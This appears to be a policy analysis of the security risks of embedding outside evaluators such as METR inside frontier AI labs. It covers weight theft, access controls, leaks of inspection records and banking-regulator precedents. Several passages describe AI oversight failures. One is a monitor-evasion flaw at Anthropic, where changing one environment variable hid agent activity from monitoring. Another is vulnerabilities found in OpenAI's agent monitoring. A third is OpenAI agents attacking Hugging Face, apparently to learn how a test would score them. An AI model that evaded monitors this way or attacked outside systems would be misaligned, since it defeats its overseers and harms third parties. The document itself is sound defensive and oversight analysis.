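- **Simulating a thief.** The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off in 2023, told the US government that auditors must be able to simulate what a malign actor could do with a stolen model. NTIA's *Facilitate appropriate access to AI systems for evaluation*, part of a report by the US telecommunications agency, quotes the comment. An inspector running this test would have to retrain the model to remove its refusals. The results show how much harm a theft would do and say little about how likely it is.
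- **Looking for sabotage.** A program can check whether anyone has altered a weight file by comparing its digital fingerprint with a stored one, and the inspector sees only a match or a mismatch. A hidden behaviour that somebody introduced during training would pass that check. Searching for it takes access to the model's inner workings.
- **Attacking the servers that run the model.** A decoy can't stand in for weights that are in use in a server's memory. A test team that breaks into such a server briefly has everything a thief would want.

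In all three cases the work can stay on the lab's machines, and the access can end with the test. An inspector who can enter the weight systems on five working days a year has 2% as many days of access as one who can enter on all 250. A patient spy would wait for those five days, but the lab would know to monitor the inspector then.

### What each control prevents

No single control covers every kind of loss.

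| Control | Loss it mainly prevents | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-issued devices that stay on site | Files and passwords ending up on machines that the lab cannot check | Photographs of a screen; memory |
| Least-privilege accounts, which open only what the task requires | Access to everything else, whether the user is a spy or an attacker with a stolen login | Misuse of what the task does require |
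| Logging | No loss directly, but the lab can detect a theft sooner and identify the thief | A theft that is over before anyone reads the log |
| Escorts | Hidden cameras, planted devices, visits to the wrong room | Anything the inspector is allowed to read or hear |
| Approval by two people | One person copying weights or widening his own permissions | Two people who collude, or an approver who doesn't look |
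| Limits on outgoing data | Bulk copies of weights or training data | Passwords and ideas, which take up almost no space |
| Screening of notes | Written details of defences or training methods leaving the building | Memory; innocent-looking wording |

Charnock and colleagues discuss nearly all of these in some form. Approval by two people is the exception, and for the weights it may be the most valuable. Suppose that an inspector can open the weight store only if one of the 60 employees with weight access approves, and that everyone's yearly chance of being a spy is again 1 in 10,000. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that at least one inspector and one possible approver are both spies is about

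6 × 60 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 1 in 280,000

Without the approval rule, the six inspectors alone would pose a risk of about 1 in 1,700. Careless approval is probably a greater danger than collusion. If approvers accept one malicious request in a hundred, that adds about 1 in 170,000 to the risk. The approver should also be a lab employee, never a second inspector, because a ministry that decided to use its inspectors as spies would control both.

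### Why data limits protect files better than ideas

If a model's weights fill two terabytes and each inspector can send 50 megabytes a day out of the building, which is generous for notes and charts, one inspector would need about 110 years to remove the whole file, and six would need 18. If they first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, the six would still need more than four years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. These figures are illustrative, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. However, the limit has to cover every exit, because one forgotten server with an unrestricted connection, or a hard disk carried out in a coat pocket, would defeat it.

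A 500-word description of a training method takes up about three kilobytes, so the same allowance would let an inspector send out more than 16,000 such descriptions every day. He could also memorize the important ones and send nothing. RAND built its five security levels around model weights, so a lab could score well on that scale and still lose its best ideas if an inspector repeated them in conversation.

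Other secrets fall in between. A password or access key is too short for a data limit to stop, but the lab can cancel it, make it expire within hours, or tie it to one device. Training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, are more like weights. Charnock and colleagues report Apollo Research's view that such material is mainly a concern when shared in bulk, so an inspector can examine a random sample at fairly low risk. Knowledge of a weakness in the defences is easy to remember, but it loses its value once the lab fixes the weakness, whereas the lab has no such remedy for a leaked training method. Fixing weaknesses quickly, which is the purpose of having inspectors, therefore also limits the harm an inspector could do.

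The main way to protect ideas is to limit how many people know each one. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers who work on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns that confirming METR doesn't have access to one model narrows down which models it does have, and that a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Such rules work well against accidental disclosures, but they help against a deliberate spy only by limiting how much any one person can reveal.

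### How banks, arms inspectors and secure facilities limit access

Charnock and colleagues collect several working examples of these controls from older forms of inspection. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must provide secured offices with individual workstations in a lockable room, and the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. Outside members of the team sign individual confidentiality agreements. This arrangement would suit an AI lab's logs well because inspectors could investigate a question in live records without being able to alter a file or install a program.

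The International Atomic Energy Agency restricts its inspectors to agreed "strategic points" in a state's declared nuclear facilities, and the state's representatives may accompany them. This works because nuclear material has to pass through certain places in a plant. Model weights also have to be in a few known places: the storage system, the servers that run the model, and the connections through which data leaves. Inspectors confined to those places could check most of the weights' protection without learning how the lab trains its models. They would miss a copy that a careless engineer had left on an undeclared machine, much as nuclear inspectors can miss an undeclared site.

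US facilities for the most sensitive intelligence go further. Visitors hand over their personal electronic devices, and cleared staff constantly escort anyone without a clearance. These rules would work well for a short visit to the weight store, but individually escorting six resident inspectors would occupy six lab employees full time. US nuclear plants must escort all visitors inside protected areas, but resident inspectors have the same access as regular employees, and the plants rely on vetting for much of what an escort would do.

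To protect a company's ideas from a rival in patent disputes, lawyers have the rival's experts read confidential source code only on the owner's secured computers. The owner logs each inspection and nobody takes copies away, but the experts still leave with whatever they understood.

### Whether on-site access is safer than remote access

Charnock and colleagues argue that, for sensitive systems, an outside evaluator is more dangerous working remotely than on site. A remote evaluator has to receive credentials over the internet and store them somewhere, so the lab's safety depends on the evaluator's own security. An attacker who takes over an account with deep access to a model might steal the weights, remove safety controls, or insert a hidden behaviour. On site, the lab owns the devices, controls the room, and can escort the evaluator.

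METR's experience supports the first half of this argument. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a web application written largely by an AI. A bug silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the page, obtained an agent's access key by asking for it, and spent three weeks using the key to run publicly available models, consuming credits worth roughly $600,000. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its evaluations produce heavy traffic anyway, and partly because the model developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill. In May another group, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models, targeted METR's staff with stolen passwords and phishing messages.

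As far as METR could establish with its security consultants, neither attack reached anything sensitive. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones, so METR's separation of the two worked. But these attackers were ordinary criminals, and an evaluator that holds keys to unreleased models would also interest a state intelligence service, which would be more patient and less likely to reveal itself by running up $600,000 of usage.

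The argument holds if inspectors get the same access on site as they would remotely. In practice they usually get far more on site, and Charnock and colleagues concede that this can pose greater risks to intellectual property than remote work. An inspector in the office overhears conversations and sees whiteboards, while a remote tester with a key to one model learns almost nothing about how the company made or guards it. Replacing remote testers with on-site inspectors therefore probably makes stolen credentials less likely and leaked ideas more likely. On-site work is clearly safer for access to the systems that hold weights, but a remote connection with a short-lived key may be better for simple questions to a model.

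Part of the benefit comes from the locked-down laptop, which a lab could also issue to an inspector who works from home, as companies do for remote employees. This would keep most of the protection against stolen keys but lose the escort and the lockable room. Working on site doesn't protect an inspector's notes if his own organisation stores them elsewhere.

### Whether auditors leak less than employees

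Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors examine a model closely with minimal security risk. These include interfaces that don't release the model's parameters, secure research environments, and legal duties like those in other audited industries. If the safeguards work, an auditor may leak less know-how than an employee, who works under looser rules and can change jobs freely. Charnock and colleagues use the same reasoning when they remark that restricted evaluators could pose less risk to trade secrets than staff.

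The argument is convincing for training methods. Much of an engineer's skill comes from having built things and seen them fail, and an inspector can't get that experience by reading about a method. Inspectors would also be few compared with the employees who leave. If 5% of a lab's 3,000 employees leave each year (an invented but ordinary rate), 150 people take what they know with them, and some join competitors. Six inspectors would hardly change how much rivals learn.

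The argument is much weaker for knowledge of the defences. An engineer usually knows the weak points of the system he works on, but an inspector's job is to collect weak points across the whole company. After a year, he may know more of them than anyone except the head of security. A foreign intelligence service would want that information, though few competitors would. The lab should judge the inspector's access by the standard it applies to its head of security.

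An evaluation group can also gather such knowledge from several labs. METR's *Updates* lists a review of one part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and of another on 5 November. Between those dates, it lists the results of the exercise in which METR and Redwood found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. Unless METR's internal separation prevents it, one researcher may know both companies' weaknesses in detail.

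### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's six people at Anthropic have employee-level accounts, the fourth step of the ladder, and no public description of the arrangement mentions access to the systems that hold weights. SecureBio, in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, is reviewing a single chapter of a risk report, which is closer to the first step. Evaluators in the middle tier are due to receive more information than SecureBio, but Anthropic hasn't said publicly how much.

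Public accounts differ on whether Anthropic restricts what METR can see or only what it can publish. A Reuters story republished by NDTV says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. A shorter CNA report and UA.News say that Anthropic can remove these categories from METR's publications, though the CNA report mentions only certain details of the architecture. A spy inside METR's team would have trouble learning the architecture if it is off limits, but a right to remove it from published reports would only keep it from readers. Both restrictions may well apply.

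According to UA.News, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This helps the inspection because people mention problems in conversation that they wouldn't put in a report. But conversation is also the one channel that managed laptops and data limits don't cover. An employee explaining why a model might misbehave will often want to explain how the company trained it, and has to remember while talking which details to withhold.

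### The dispute over observers

In October an unnamed source told Reuters about two measures under discussion to stop embedded evaluators from leaking Anthropic's and OpenAI's secrets. Lab employees would observe the evaluators as they worked, and nobody embedded at one lab could work at another at the same time. The companies' replies to Reuters discussed control over publications but didn't mention observers. The terms reported for METR a few days later don't mention them either.

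The rule against working at two labs at once seems easy to accept, given the dangers of sharing inspectors between labs. Observers are more controversial, because employees may not admit to a security failure in front of a colleague who might tell their manager. An observer also learns which problems the inspectors are pursuing, so the company could clean up those problems before the inspectors reach them. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who control evaluators' access or notes too tightly could undermine the evaluators' independence, or at least their credibility. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR itself proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff.

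Supporters of observation can point to the IAEA, whose inspectors have worked for decades with the inspected state's representatives beside them, and to OpenAI, where company staff accompanied METR and Redwood during the summer exercise and the two researchers still found new vulnerabilities. Nobody knows what they would have found alone. The IAEA precedent supports only part of the proposal, because much of a nuclear inspector's work consists of taking measurements, which don't depend on who is in the room. Employees may answer interview questions differently when company staff are present.

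An observer can stop an inspector from photographing a screen or plugging in a drive, but can't stop him from remembering what he hears. In interviews, observers therefore protect little, beyond reminding people to stay on the subject, and they do the most damage to candour. At the weight store, they protect the most and do the least damage to candour. The sensible compromise is to have someone from the lab's security staff present whenever inspectors work on systems that hold weights, to rely on logs for ordinary computer work, and to leave interviews private. Evaluators have to negotiate for private interviews, but a law that creates government inspectors could give those inspectors the right to hold them.

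## How inspection records can be stolen

An inspector who hears about a security failure in a private interview has to write it down, or nobody can hold the lab to fixing it. The record can then leak even if every inspector is honest. An attacker who breaks into the inspectorate's computers could find a list of the lab's weaknesses, compiled by people with permission to look for them. This risk depends on which records the inspectorate stores and how well it protects them, and hardly at all on how many inspectors it employs.

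### From a note to an archive

One of METR's findings at Anthropic shows how little an attacker would have to steal. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring covered only the agent traffic that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, changed the label and hid the agent's activity from the monitor. Anyone who controlled an agent inside the company could have used a one-sentence description of this flaw to work unobserved.

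That flaw is now public. An unpublished finding of the same kind would pass through several documents, each with more readers than the last.

| Record | What it contains | Who can read it | How long it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working notes | The name of the setting, the commands tried, ideas not yet tested | The inspector and perhaps his team | Until the lab fixes the flaw; longer for the untested ideas |
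| Draft report | Steps for reproducing the flaw | The team, and the lab's security staff, managers and lawyers | Until the fix |
| Final report | The flaw, its seriousness, the lab's reply and a deadline | The inspectorate's managers and any agency they send it to | Until the fix, and the deadline suggests how long that will be |
| Published version | A description without the working details | Everybody | Briefly, if it shows where to look |
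| Archive | All of the above, from every inspection | System administrators, and staff who joined years later | Possibly years |

Inspection records remain useful to an attacker after the lab fixes the individual flaws, because they also show how the lab builds its systems and which mistakes it repeats. If the files show that a lab has failed three times to close the accounts of people who left, an attacker will look for another open account. Every handover also leaves copies of the records in mailboxes, where they are easy to overlook.

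### Why a shared archive is a richer target

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised 1,010 banks and branches in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). Many are small community banks of little interest to a foreign intelligence service. An AI inspectorate might cover only five labs, but that service would want the model weights of all five.

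A thief who wants any frontier model needs only one lab with an open door. Suppose that at a given moment each lab has a 20% chance of a serious flaw that the inspectors have recorded and the lab hasn't fixed. One lab's file then gives the thief a 20% chance of finding a way in. If the labs' flaws are independent, five files together give him

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

The 20% figure is invented, but a shared archive would be the better target at any realistic value. A thief could also use the archive to compare the labs and pick the weakest. A flaw recorded at one lab may exist at another that uses the same supplier's software.

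In a letter to the US Treasury, four financial trade groups called agency systems "concentrated repositories" of sensitive information on many firms (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter*, 2025). The groups want their members to hand over less information, so they have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. But the Treasury had disclosed in December 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through a supplier. A lab that spent years reaching SL4 would gain little if it then sent a list of its remaining flaws to an agency at SL2.

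### The email breach at the Comptroller's office

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC about odd activity in the agency's email system. According to a letter the OCC (2025) sent to bank chief executives, an intruder had taken over a service account, a type of account used by software rather than a person, with administrator-level privileges that gave access to other people's mailboxes. The OCC shut the account down the next day.

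By then the intruder had been reading mail for about 21 months. Banking Dive reports that the breach involved more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails from May 2023 onwards, though Tech Monitor puts the start in June. The OCC (2025) told Congress the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

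Some banks learned how serious the breach was only from the press, according to Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*. JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, and Banking Dive cites a report that Bank of America did too. Citigroup kept sending it. The bank was under a consent order that brought tighter oversight, and a source told Banking Dive that it didn't usually email classified information anyway. The trade groups complained that some examiners were still asking banks to submit sensitive data through the existing channels.

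It isn't clear whether the emails would have helped a thief. A bank's capital figures don't help anybody break into its network, but Robertson and colleagues report that banks also routinely gave the OCC vulnerability assessments and reports on their cyber defences, and that in mid-April 2025 the agency still hadn't told them whether the intruder had seen any. Such material would make up a larger share of the emails at an inspectorate for AI lab security, so the same breach there would probably do more damage.

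The breach also disrupted supervision, because banks refused to share information with the OCC. A former OCC lawyer called this a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them. A lab that resented its inspectors would have a good excuse to withhold information after a similar breach.

### Records that left with the staff

In the OCC's earlier case, an employee copied a large number of files onto two thumb drives in November 2015, the week before he retired. The OCC discovered this ten months later, when it reviewed two years of downloads after introducing a rule requiring a supervisor's approval to copy files to such drives (OCC, 2016). The former employee could not find the drives, which held more than 10,000 records, including personal information.

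The files would probably not have helped a thief. The agency had encrypted the drives and found no evidence that anybody had misused the files, and its notice does not mention any details of banks' security among them. The ten-month delay is more worrying, because a spy could have used the same method and had most of a year to use the files before anybody noticed.

Eight departing employees of the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, improperly took sensitive information in late 2015 and early 2016, according to the agency's inspector general. One took highly sensitive parts of the plans that large banks must write for winding themselves up in a crisis.

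### The New York Fed documents at Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where he had examined banks, and joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Jason Gross, a friend still at the New York Fed, then emailed confidential documents to Bansal's personal address. Bansal forwarded them to his Goldman account and shared some with colleagues. New York's state regulator counted about 35 documents, sent on about 20 occasions, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*. The leak took place between July and September, according to Newsday. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve (2015) barred Bansal from banking for life.

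Goldman wanted the material for its business advising other banks on how to satisfy their supervisors. It had put Bansal on a team advising a bank he used to examine, although the New York Fed had sent it a notice forbidding this until early 2015. According to JD Supra, the Federal Reserve alleged that a Goldman executive hired Bansal to learn how the Fed ran its stress tests and judged banks' risk management. This information would not help anyone break into a bank. In an AI inspectorate, the equivalent would be a former inspector who now works at one lab asking an old colleague what a rival is doing, which threatens the rival's algorithmic insights more than its weights.

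Bansal lost his own access when he left, but he still got files through Gross. Closing an inspector's accounts on the day he leaves therefore protects the archive only if his remaining colleagues can't open files they don't need.

### How the records change the added risk

The contribution of outside attacks on the archive to the added risk, i, is roughly the yearly chance of a serious break-in at the inspectorate times the chance that what the thief finds there makes a weight theft succeed when it would otherwise have failed. One break-in a decade, or 10% a year, seems plausible given the OCC's experience. The second chance is a guess. If it is 1%, the records add 0.1% a year, compared with 0.06% for six inspectors who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming spies. So the inspectorate's computers could easily be a bigger danger than its staff. They are also easier to improve, since an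 agency can quickly decide to store less.

### What safer record-keeping costs

US bank supervisors have started to store fewer sensitive bank documents. In July 2026 the three main federal agencies issued a joint statement that lets banks mark requested documents as highly sensitive (OCC, *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*, 2026). Examples include network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, which are simulated attacks (Orrick, *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials*, 2026). Examiners can then read these documents at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or take away a redacted or summarised version (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information*, 2026). The agencies also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if its confidential information is compromised,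 although banks can't sue to enforce this, according to Pape's *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks*.

Keeping detailed findings at the lab suits resident inspectors best, because they are already there. When the banks stopped sending files in 2025, the OCC said that its on-site examiners still had access to bank information. A lab already has to protect its own list of known flaws, so storing the inspectors' findings beside it adds little risk.

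The drawback of keeping inspection records at the lab is that the lab controls the evidence against itself. It could alter a file, lose one, or lock the inspectors out during a dispute. The inspectorate could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any change. The lab could also store the files encrypted while the inspectorate holds the key, so a thief would have to steal the files from one and the key from the other. Neither measure stops the lab from deleting everything, so a third party would need to hold a second encrypted copy. Charnock and colleagues mention escrowed notes, which outsiders hold in this way, as one option.

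**Separating files by lab.** If each lab's findings sit in a separate system, one break-in exposes only one lab. Each system also needs its own administrators, because at the OCC one privileged account opened the separate mailboxes of more than 100 people. The inspectorate has to pay for several systems instead of one, and its staff can no longer search for a flaw across labs. If inspectors at one lab find a hole in a widely used program, somebody has to warn the inspectors at the others without sending the whole file. Separation seems worth the trouble for five labs, though it wouldn't be for 1,010 banks.

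Inspectors could leave technical detail out of their reports to headquarters until the lab fixes the flaw. Headquarters might receive only "serious flaw in agent monitoring, open for 40 days". That still gives a thief a hint, but he would have to find the flaw himself. But a manager who reads only this can't judge whether the flaw is serious or whether the lab's repair works. The inspectors on site would have to check the repair, and an inspector from outside the team should sometimes repeat the check, in case the team has grown too friendly with the lab.

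Public reports raise the same problem. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including recommendations that the lab hasn't yet addressed, which comes close to publishing a list of unfixed flaws. They would let the lab redact sensitive information and have the evaluator state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. That should work if the redactions cover every unfixed flaw. A lab that wants credit for its repairs would then have a reason to finish them before the next report.

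**Deleting old records.** Deletion helps less than one might expect against an intruder who stays. If an agency keeps records for D months and the intruder goes unnoticed for L months, he can read

D + L

months of material. With the OCC's 21 months, cutting retention from ten years to three months reduces the total from 141 months to 24. That is a big improvement, but most of the remaining 24 months is mail that arrived while the intruder was watching. Only faster detection would protect it.

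Deletion also removes the inspectorate's record of past problems, so it can't show that a lab ignored the same warning twice. US law requires agencies to keep many records. Norton (2026), in *Federal Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*, explains that even under the new banking procedures, examiners can document their conclusions and keep a historical record. A reasonable rule would be to delete the steps for reproducing a flaw once somebody has verified the repair, and to keep a short entry with the date, the seriousness and the lab's response. This rule would also leave less information for a court to demand. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which had to hand over a consultant's report on its own data breach.

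The easiest remedy is for inspectors to request less information. According to the trade groups' letter, banks receive about 100 requests for information before an examination and 75 to 100 more during it, a quarter of which duplicate other agencies' requests.

### METR's own protections

METR said in February 2026 that it limits who knows about each unreleased model and gives every evaluation its own secret copy of the code. It also uses codenames for developers as well as models, such as the "playful-panda lab", so a thief who stole one project's messages might not know at first which company they concerned. Codenames would do little to hide the subject of a security finding, though, because the details can identify the company. For example, a note about the label on Claude Code traffic would be enough to identify Anthropic.

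METR also restricts most services to approved devices, and its staff log in with a method that resists phishing. Some sensitive files open only on authorised machines. Software watches the logs for signs of a stolen account and escalates any alert that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. As described, that is much better than the OCC's 21 months. But METR doesn't explain how it protects service accounts, the kind of account that the OCC's intruder used.

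All of this is METR's own description. The outside evidence it offers is a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor checks the design of controls on a given date. The stricter Type II also tests whether the controls work over several months. The theft of METR's agent key happened only weeks after METR published the description, on a researcher's personal cloud server, which controls on official machines may not cover.

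The description was also written before six METR staff moved into Anthropic in October, so it covers model access and company information more than long lists of security flaws. It includes no rule for deleting old records. METR could adopt one more easily than a federal agency could, subject to its contracts and any legal duty to preserve evidence.

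## How inspectors find security weaknesses

Keeping a record of a lab's weaknesses is worth the risk only if the inspectors find some that the lab has missed. The number of missed weaknesses depends on how good the lab's security already is, and public evidence on that is limited.

### How secure the labs are

Labs don't publish their security level (SL) on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to estimate it. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from about June 2026, put the labs broadly at SL3. If both estimates are right, the typical lab gained perhaps half a level in a year. Neither source rates labs individually, and both predate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

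A single rating also hides how uneven a lab's security can be. The essay credits Anthropic with two measures at or near SL4: only approved programs can run, and the network limits how much data can leave. But Anthropic had three lapses in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The essay doesn't report that anybody copied weights, but the last incident followed the supplier route that a weight thief might use. An inspector would probably achieve more by looking for such exceptions than by confirming the overall rating.

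### Who counts as an insider

A lab can meet its own security standard and still be open to theft by the people with the most access. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. But from 14 May 2025 it excluded insiders working for a foreign state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have access to systems that process the model weights or can request it for a limited time. The promise still covered other employees who tried to gain access.

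The wording led to a dispute about the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models in their data centres. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not Anthropic's insiders, so the promise about corporate spies applied to them. An executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights from machines in the company's buildings, and Habryka doubted Anthropic could stop it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic made no exceptions for cloud environments. He and a colleague also pointed to the May exclusion, which they read as covering people at the cloud companies.

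Habryka estimated that the excluded group would number 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included data-centre staff, rather than the 50 to 100 he and others had assumed. Clinton's colleague doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the group's definition depended on access to the machines, whether authorised or not.

He estimated a roughly 6% chance that one of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year, and the colleague thought executives were unlikely to approve one. A conspiracy of executives does seem far-fetched, but a foreign intelligence service might get similar physical access by bribing one data-centre technician. Anthropic issued a new version of the policy in February 2026, but a lab needs to know who can reach those machines, whatever term its policy uses for them. An inspector could count the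 people with access if the law let him see the cloud companies' records as well as the lab's.

### Checking one claim from start to finish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify labs' safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. For example, a lab might claim that only 60 named employees can copy the weights (the number is invented).

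The inspector first has to make the claim precise enough to test. "The weights" could mean the released model, or every internal version, including half-trained copies and variants without refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges labs to compile full inventories of their internal models, and notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report grouped related models under one name instead of listing each. The location of the copies also matters. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. A list of employees leaves out contractors, cloud staff, software accounts and AI agents.

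Next the inspector asks for evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends that labs tell regulators how many people have each tier of access, how the lab vets them, what it logs, and how often staff break security rules. It recommends putting this information in a confidential annex because it could help a malicious insider. A lab that has never counted the people in each tier may have weak access controls.

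He then compares the lab's list with the live systems:

| Who can copy the weights | On the lab's list | According to the live systems |
|---|---|---|
| Employees on the list | 60 | 60 |
| People who have moved to other teams | 0 | 5 |
| Administrators who can give themselves access | 0 | 6 |
| Software accounts | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 74 |

The claim is 14 accounts too low, although nobody has lied. The number of people with access may be higher still. If 40 engineers can change a program that runs under one of those software accounts, each of them might be able to use that account's access.

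It matters that the inspector can search all the accounts himself. If the lab had shown him a random 100 of its 3,000 staff accounts, the chance that the sample included at least one of the five people who had moved would be about

1 − (1 − 100/3,000)⁵ ≈ 16%

An inspector can't learn everything from the systems, so he also talks to staff. He might ask the engineers who last repaired the weight store in the middle of the night how they got access. If they borrowed a colleague's login because the approval process was too slow, the permissions will look correct even though the lab's claim about who can access the weights is false. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining evidence from systems, staff and documents because each can expose errors in the others.

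The permissions show what the lab intends to allow, so the inspector commissions a test of whether the systems actually enforce them. A team of skilled outsiders starts with an ordinary employee's account and tries to reach a decoy file. Only a few people at the lab should know the test date. The testers report how far they got, whether anybody noticed, and if so, how quickly. If their attempts set off no alarm, the lab has a problem even if they failed to reach the file.

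Finally, the inspector checks the repair. Deleting the five leftover permissions takes minutes, but more will soon appear if nobody tells the security team when people change jobs. So the inspector returns a few weeks later, runs the same search, and follows the next ten transfers to see whether access ends on time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

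Even a complete inspection has limits. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, and each higher level relies less on the company's own information. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two infeasible for now. By their account, auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. In the example, the inspector could show that the lab's claim was false, but he couldn't prove that nobody had hidden a copy.

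### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests whether a nuclear plant's guards can stop an attack by staging one, rather than relying on records and interviews. At least once every three years, a trained team carries out a mock assault on each plant. The attackers carry weapons that fire laser beams, and try to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor core. In the 1990s, an earlier version of the programme exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested, even though the NRC had approved their security plans and staff knew when the attackers were coming.

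Labs could copy much of this, but the choice of attacker matters more for them. US rules don't require a nuclear plant to defend itself against a foreign state, so the mock attackers represent something closer to a terrorist group. For AI labs, foreign states are the main worry. A lab that fends off good commercial testers has evidence that it can withstand attackers of that quality, but little evidence that it meets SL4. Few people outside intelligence agencies can imitate a leading state cyber service, and Thiergart suggested that the US intelligence community could support this kind of testing. A government inspectorate could probably arrange that more easily than a nonprofit, although the testing would bring intelligence staff close to the weights.

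The nuclear programme also shows why a company shouldn't supply the attackers who test its own guards. In 2004 the industry picked Wackenhut, a security company that guarded nearly half of the country's plants, to manage the attackers. A lab that selects its own testers has a similar conflict of interest, because it can hire people who won't embarrass it.

### What METR and Redwood found

Nobody has published an embedded inspection of this kind at a frontier lab. The closest evidence comes from three short engagements about AI agents.

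METR's three-week review at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. It covered whether the company's monitor captures what agents do and detects harmful behaviour. METR's account doesn't mention a test of the next stage, in which a flag has to reach a human reviewer in time. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated human review either. A delay at this stage could also defeat protection of the model weights, because an alarm about bulk copying can't prevent the theft if the reviewer opens it after the copying has finished.

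The investigation at OpenAI instead sought to explain why the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor (CNBC, 2026), and METR took no payment. The team established how large the attack was and concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test would score them. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six as the team asked for better data and clarified how OpenAI had compiled the records.

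In the third engagement, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer. METR published the results on 22 October, after OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

None of these was an audit of weight security. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments start with agent monitoring, agents' permissions and model behaviour. They list weight protection among the areas evaluators could add later. In September 2026 they knew of no embedded assessment of agents' security controls, which are closer to weight security than monitoring is.

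Still, the results support the case for inspection. Both exercises that set out to find weaknesses found some, with one or two people in three weeks, at companies that employ capable security staff. Inspectors would probably find weaknesses in weight storage at a lower rate, because agent monitoring is new and changes constantly, whereas companies have been restricting access to valuable files for decades and can hire ordinary security firms to test those restrictions.

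### Why small teams miss things

The OpenAI investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents used. Three people reading the board for six eight-hour days, at ten seconds an entry, would have got through about 4% of it. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable. An inspector looking for signs of theft in a lab's access logs would face the same problem, and would also have to consider whether the lab's own model was suitable for searching them.

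Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubts that six people can audit a lab, told Global Security Mag that auditors of large systems make real discoveries in the areas they have time to reach. He called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". His complaint is mostly about what a clean report means. Six people can find weaknesses, as one person did at Anthropic, but they can't infer from a month with few findings that few weaknesses remain.

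A larger team can at least estimate what it has missed. If two inspectors search the same system separately, one finding a weaknesses and the other b, with c on both lists, the total is roughly

a × b / c

Suppose one inspector finds 12 weaknesses and a second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second inspector found half of the first one's list, so he probably finds about half of all the weaknesses, which would put the total at about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are still to be found. The method tends to underestimate the total, because both inspectors notice the easy weaknesses and overlook the same difficult ones. It also takes two people to do one job, and few evaluators have the staff for that. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff for all its work, according to CNBC, and Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators will have to take people off other projects.

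Money is becoming less of an obstacle. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. But METR built its reputation by studying the capabilities and behaviour of AI models. Inspecting weight security requires people who know cloud permissions, server hardware and the methods of human spies, whom the labs also want to hire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors fill such gaps through subcontractors and joint teams, but this would spread sensitive knowledge across more organisations.

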